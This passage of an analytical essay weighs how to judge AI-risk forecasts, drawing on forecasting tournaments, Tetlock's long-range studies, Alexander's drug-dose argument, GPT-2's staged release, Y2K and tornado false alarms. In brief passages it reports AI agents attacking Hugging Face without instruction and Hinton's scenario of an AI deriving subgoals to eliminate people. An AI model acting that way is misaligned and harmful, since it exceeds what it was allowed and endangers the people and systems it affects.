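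This is weak evidence that the least worried people have the best judgement, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, someone who puts it at 0.5 percent and assumes the others agree will predict their forecasts well. Someone who makes the same assumption but puts it at 10 percent will predict them badly, whichever of the two is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate how worried others were.

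Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may know each other's opinions without knowing more about the future.

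Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock report that reciprocal scores and real accuracy are highly correlated in the short run. But they say researchers should trust reciprocal scores only where the scores have proved useful, for example by helping to predict actual events. The follow-up gives some reason for caution on AI. The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts on AI questions, but assigned the actual results on the four tests less than half the probability that the experts did.

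### Forecasts over 25 years

People who doubt all long-range forecasts often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the tournament. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he tested forecasts by specialists in politics and economics. They struggled to beat specialists from other fields, or to beat simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader and economic growth. Readers often remember the book as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that forecasting more than five years ahead is useless. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject both readings in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Accuracy fell for more distant events, but the book had no data that could show whether forecasting beyond five years was useless.

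The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's earlier study mostly covered three to five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Most forecasts in his later Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, covered one to six months. Superforecasters' estimates for 2100 therefore reach much further ahead than the forecasts that earned them their reputation.

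Open Philanthropy also searched for old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found most of them hard to learn from. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and researchers often had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Critics who judge the founders of AI by a few quotations face the same problems.

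In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. By 2022 he could check the 25-year forecasts. He and his colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated the countries where these things happened from those where they didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

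For nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 over 5 years and 0.97 over 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, specialists had no clear advantage, and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his colleagues, gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. Specialists gave North Korea a 72 percent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, compared with 52 percent from generalists. They also gave lower chances than generalists to several countries that did not become one, such as Japan and South Korea (5 percent against 10).

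These results are some of the best evidence for using short-run accuracy to judge long-run claims. Specialists on nuclear weapons had an advantage in 5-year forecasts and kept it in 25-year forecasts, while specialists on borders had no advantage in either. But the long-run questions differed from the short-run ones only in their dates, and a warning of extinction has much less in common with a forecast about test scores or radiologists.

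Tetlock and his colleagues had also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because alarm makes their work seem more important. They found that forecasters in general overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than generalists. This gives some reason to doubt that experts who warn about their own field usually exaggerate the danger, though nuclear specialists may differ from AI scientists.

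The study was very small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists. They answered quickly, and 65 percent of their forecasts were zero. Only three of the countries they considered, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Chance events could also have changed the scores. Specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of building a bomb, and Tetlock and his colleagues think the specialists' advantage would have survived if it had. That advantage would have vanished quickly if an Iranian bomb had led other countries in the region to build their own.

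The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two subjects differed because a country needs a definite set of things to build a nuclear weapon, including technology and leaders who want one, so specialists can learn what to look for. Borders change for many reasons that vary from place to place. AI catastrophe may be harder to forecast than either, because there are no past cases to learn the warning signs from. Tetlock's team chose kinds of event that happen in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. In 1997 they also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat over the next century, which is a closer match for the warnings about AI, but the last of those forecasts won't be settled until 2097.

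### What the 2030 questions could show

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who forecast well over two or three years also did well over eight, and whether those who did well over eight years disagree with the other forecasters about 2100. The second check would be a better test than the present one because the questions reach further ahead.

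If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, that will be almost no evidence about which group is right about long-run risk, because both groups thought one was very unlikely by then. The AI experts put the chance at 0.35 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent. A reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand would afterwards favour the superforecasters by about 50.1 percent to 49.9.

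One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he says so, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, though the answer depends on one man's opinion. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

Much of the disagreement about danger would remain even if such machines arrived. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent, which was still six times as high. When the institute asked about extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3 percent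 and the experts' was 7 percent, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how soon the danger would come.

Better questions might separate the two sides sooner. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A forecasting record on these questions would be more useful to a senator than one on test scores, because the two sides would have said beforehand how much each answer should count.

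## Whether a warning that came early is a failed prediction

A senator who has to vote on AI soon can't wait for the questions that resolve in 2030. Before she votes, she will hear the complaint that people have warned about AI for years and nothing terrible has happened. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that this complaint often misreads what the warnings claimed.

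### The doctor and the untested drug

In his example, a patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and feels fine. The doctor accepts that 100 milligrams was safe but warns him not to take more. The patient takes 250 milligrams and then 500, ignoring a new warning each time, and nothing happens. He decides the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

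The doctor said that nobody knew whether the dose would kill him, which was true at every dose. She never predicted that 100 milligrams would. Alexander argues that a warning that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction if the thing doesn't happen now.

The patient's survival is still some evidence that the drug is harmless. Alexander shows how to measure such evidence with an example from the war in Ukraine, where some people feared that each new type of American weapon might provoke Vladimir Putin into using a nuclear weapon. A reader considers two theories equally likely. On the first, each new weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking him, and on the second it has none. Three new weapons arrive and Putin uses no nuclear weapon. The probability of that result is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94 percent, under the first theory and 100 percent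 under the second. The odds between the theories move from 1:1 to 0.94:1, so the reader's belief in the first falls only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent.

A theory that gives disaster a 90 percent chance at each step does much worse. It gave three quiet steps a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so belief in it falls from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. The same calculation works for other levels of confidence and longer quiet periods:

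| Chance of disaster at each step | Belief after 3 safe steps | After 10 | After 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 33% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

How much a quiet outcome should count against someone therefore depends on how confident he was. Hinton's forecast about radiologists belongs near the bottom of the table, because he called it completely obvious. His warning of extinction belongs near the top, because he gave it a much lower probability. According to a Hungarian report, Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), he put the chance at 10 to 20 percent within three decades in December 2024, up from his earlier estimate of 10 percent. Even 20 percent, spread evenly over 30 years, is about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, so a quiet year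 should count against him less than one safe step counts against the 2 percent theory.

### Whether the danger rises

Alexander's argument applies only when the danger grows with each step. He contrasts the doctor with an imaginary pundit who says before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. That danger doesn't grow from one election to the next, so once the pundit has been wrong repeatedly, people should go back to whatever they believed before they heard her. The doctor's case is different because every substance, even water, becomes toxic at some dose. Alexander thinks AI resembles the drug, because it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists.

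Some of his readers disagreed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One complained that the principle assumes the point in dispute. Everyone accepts that enough of a drug will kill a patient, but people who dismiss the danger from AI deny that it will become deadly once it is capable enough. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool without goals of its own has no reason to accept the comparison.

The comparison works better for some dangers than for others. An AI that is better at finding flaws in software is more useful to a hacker, so the danger of cyberattacks probably rises with capability. An AI would also need aims that lead it to try to take over, and it isn't obvious that more capable AIs will have such aims. Alexander's examples, hacking and terrorism, are much smaller dangers than extinction.

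Another commenter argued that the danger may not rise, because people learn to defend themselves. He thought enough defenders could probably stop a dangerous AI trained with ten times the computing power of their own AIs, if they had practised on weaker ones. Someone else replied that rival countries and companies would own the defending systems, which might not be trustworthy either. The attack on Hugging Face supports this reply, because the attacking agents came from a company whose help defenders would want.

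One reader asked when the doctor should admit that she was wrong and the drug is harmless. Another replied with the example of a forecaster who is 99 percent sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. If it hasn't happened after one day, his confidence should barely change. If it hasn't happened after 990 days, his confidence should fall to about 50 percent, because he originally gave the last ten days a probability of about 1 percent, the same as he gave to the event not happening at all. Alexander's example was Fidel Castro. If Castro had lived to 110, people should still have believed he was mortal, but if he had lived to 150, they should have begun to doubt it.

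Actuaries have tables of human lifespans, but nobody has a comparable table for when AI might become dangerous. A commenter pointed out that it isn't even clear whether to measure progress towards the danger in years, computing power or training data. Without such a scale, nobody can say when the danger is overdue, and someone who warns of it without a probability or a date can never be proved wrong. Another commenter compared claims about the danger of human-level AI to the Bible verse about a day and hour that no man knows.

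Hinton has sometimes given a number that doesn't help people judge his warning. When the Spectator's Ben Lazarus asked him how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, he first said he didn't want to give a number. When pressed, he said that someone who faces two alternatives and has very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 percent, which he called a very sloppy summary of the French philosopher Pascal. That rule would give 50 percent to any danger that people understand badly, and Hinton gave no date for his estimate. Scientists who want their warnings taken seriously would do better to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

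### GPT-2

In the same discussion, a commenter asked for a link to a single prediction about the dangers of AI that had turned out false. The critic he was answering had assumed there were many but admitted having no idea where to find them. One common candidate is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, an early language model.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It feared that people would use the full version to write fake news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. Many headlines said the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model on 5 November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

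OpenAI had acted much like Alexander's doctor, except that it controlled the dose. It increased the size of the model in four steps and looked for harm after each. It never said that misuse was likely, so the months without apparent harm did little to refute its warning, though they were much stronger evidence against the claim in the headlines.

It is less clear whether the danger then rose as models became more capable. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propagandists and scammers who use its much better models, and it has said that the propaganda mostly failed to reach large audiences. The misuse it feared in 2019 did happen, but its reports don't suggest that convincing fake news overwhelmed the public. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the harm, so its reports are not conclusive.

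The break-in at Hugging Face was more alarming, but it doesn't vindicate the warning about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people would do with machine-written text, whereas in 2026 its agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. If any harm from any later model could prove the warning right, nothing could have proved it wrong. A fair assessment would have to rate the warning low on the size of the harm and couldn't rate its calibration, because OpenAI never gave a probability.

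Withholding the full model did little harm, though researchers complained that they couldn't study it. In August 2019, two young computer scientists published a copy they had built themselves, and after that, withholding the original protected people from very little.

### Harm that people prevent

When a precaution works, the harm it prevents never happens, so there is no harm to show that the precaution was needed. If the patient had followed his doctor's advice, he would have lived, and he might have gone on thinking that 1,000 milligrams was safe. GPT-2 is a poor example because OpenAI eventually released the full model, and the delay can't explain why so little harm followed once anyone could download it.

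The year 2000 computer problem is a harder case. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, which meant that many computers would confuse 2000 with 1900. Some experts expected failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated, while many programmers concluded that the repairs had worked. The best evidence for the first view comes from countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less than the United States but didn't suffer noticeably more. The economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed.

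Some faults did get through. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The experts were therefore right that computers needed repairs, but they may have been wrong about how many, and an error of this kind doesn't show that power stations would have failed.

People can tell an averted harm from a false alarm only by comparing those who took the precaution with similar people who didn't. Developers can make this kind of comparison for some AI risks by testing the same model with and without a safeguard, but nobody can make it for human extinction, because there is only one humanity. A defender of the warnings who credits precautions for a decade without disaster should at least name the precautions and show what they stopped. Otherwise a critic could just as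 well say there was no danger.

### What a false alarm costs

Even a warning that proves false may have been worth acting on. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has a probability *p*, taking it is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the precaution costs one twentieth of the loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 5 percent.

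A city, for instance, can spend $1 million on temporary barriers whenever forecasters warn of a flood that would do $20 million of damage. If each warning has a 5 percent chance of being right, the city will spend $20 million over 20 warnings and can expect to prevent one flood, so it breaks even despite 19 false alarms. Residents who count only the false alarms will think the forecasters incompetent, but the city gains by acting on their warnings whenever the probability of a flood is above 5 percent.

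The threshold rises if the precaution is less effective or more expensive. If the barriers prevent only half the damage, the city needs a 10 percent chance of a flood to justify them. If they also cost $5 million, the chance must be 50 percent. A critic of AI regulation can accept the formula and argue that the rules cost far more than a twentieth of what they would save.

The harm that Hinton's preferred precaution would cause is hard to estimate. He wants companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that an AI model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug makers have to do for the FDA, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He cites thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, as the result of letting companies release a product first and having people sue afterwards. But delay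 also harms people. Radiology software already needs FDA approval, and slow approval of a tool that finds more cancers leaves some women with tumours that doctors could have caught.

The formula works poorly for extinction, because the loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense. The same reasoning would justify equally drastic measures against every imaginable extinction, including one that a precaution might cause. Hinton gives a better reason for treating this danger as special. He told The Guardian in November 2026 that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Nobody could learn from an extinction the way other patients can learn from the one who took 1,000 milligrams. That is a reason to act on a smaller probability, though it doesn't raise the probability.

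False alarms may also reduce trust. The city gains from its 20 warnings only if it puts up the barriers every time. If the council ignores the warnings after the tenth, it will have spent $10 million and may still lose $20 million to a flood.

### What tornado warnings reveal about trust

Weather forecasters have tested this worry more than anyone else. About three-quarters of the tornado warnings issued by the US National Weather Service are false alarms. That rate may be sensible as long as people keep taking shelter, because half an hour in a shelter is a small inconvenience compared with being killed.

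The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Simmons and Sutter compared parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. They examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other things that affect casualties, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

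These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. Simmons and Sutter also found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters couldn't reduce casualties simply by waiting until they were surer.

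*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment on icy roads. Participants saw a series of overnight temperature forecasts, along with a computer's advice, and decided each time whether to pay for salting a town's roads. If they didn't and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. Different groups received advice with different rates of false alarms. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high, which supports the worry that false alarms reduce trust, but also when it was very low. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

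Surveys of people in tornado-prone areas give mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they didn't know their county's false-alarm rate. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which covers four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Surveys rely on what people remember or expect to do, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than casualties are, but these results make it hard to claim that false alarms always destroy trust.

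Warnings about AI differ from all of these. People in Oklahoma have seen tornadoes and know that the next warning may be real, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. One agency issues the tornado warnings, and everyone learns within an hour or so whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and most have no moment at which they turn out true or false. Trust might fall faster without a real disaster to restore it, or it might hold up better because most people never notice that a deadline has passed. The tornado studies can't show which is more likely. Their finding that people decide better when they know the probability seems the most likely to apply to AI, since it concerns how people use a warning and not what the warning is about.

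### Hinton's deadlines

In the autumn of 2026 Hinton gave two warnings with dates. In the first, after the Capitol briefing on 16 September, he said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, NDTV Profit reports. HuffPost's Greek edition points out that the briefing was not a formal hearing, so there is no transcript or sworn testimony.

Reports differ about what the year refers to. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's article *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* puts Hinton's answer straight after his remark about when researchers expect superintelligence, so he seems to expect it within about a year. NDTV Profit's version is more credible because it includes the question he was answering. If the Turkish version is right, Hinton would be plainly wrong if superintelligence hadn't arrived by the end of 2027. Under NDTV Profit's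 version, nothing in particular has to happen by September 2027. He would be wrong only if people could still bring AI under control after doing nothing for a year, and they might not find that out until much later.

He gave the second warning in an interview with The Guardian, which appeared on 3 November according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He added that this "may" finally get people's attention. The "may" is about whether people will pay attention, not whether the disaster will happen. He was therefore predicting a disaster by the end of 2027, and reports that he merely thought it possible soften what he said.

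This prediction is much easier to grade because, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax, Hinton named the kinds of event he meant: a week-long financial shutdown or an AI attack that cuts off power. People could still disagree about whether it came true. Hackers already use AI, so almost any large cyberattack in 2027 could be attributed to it. A power cut could also be serious but far less severe than Chernobyl, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Both sides would do well to agree now on how many people must lose power, for how long, and how much of the attack AI must have carried out.

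Others also expect such an event. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, relays an October report by Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for a first AI disaster that would provoke a public outcry. The specialists Axios consulted expected it within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack on banks, the internet, electricity or water. If people who think extinction is very unlikely expect the same event, Hinton will deserve less credit for predicting it.

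To use invented numbers, a good judge of AI's dangers might be right about such a prediction 60 percent of the time, and a poor judge 20 percent. A miss would halve the odds that Hinton is a good judge, and a hit would triple them. The reader in the earlier example began with a 10 percent belief in the risk and reached 21 percent after the scientist's warning. A miss would lower her belief to about 18 percent, and a hit would raise it to about 26 percent.

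Those figures cover only what the event would show about Hinton, but its cause would matter more. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his account, in which an AI pursues whatever goal people have given it and "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. If criminals used AI to black out a city, Hinton would have been right about the date, but the attack would be little evidence about whether an AI would form such subgoals. If agents caused the blackout on their own while pursuing some harmless task, that would be direct evidence for part of his account, and equally strong whether or not he had predicted it.

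Hinton himself distinguishes between the two dangers. He told The Guardian that people could recover from a Chernobyl, and that his gut feeling was "that we're still in control". He even hopes the shock of such a disaster would make world leaders act, which could make extinction less likely. If the disaster doesn't happen by his deadline, tighter security could be one reason, because AI companies have strengthened theirs since the attack on Hugging Face. His defenders could fairly say that precautions had averted the disaster if they could point to an attack that was stopped this way. If they can't, he will have been wrong about a second confident deadline, and people should give less weight to the next date he names.
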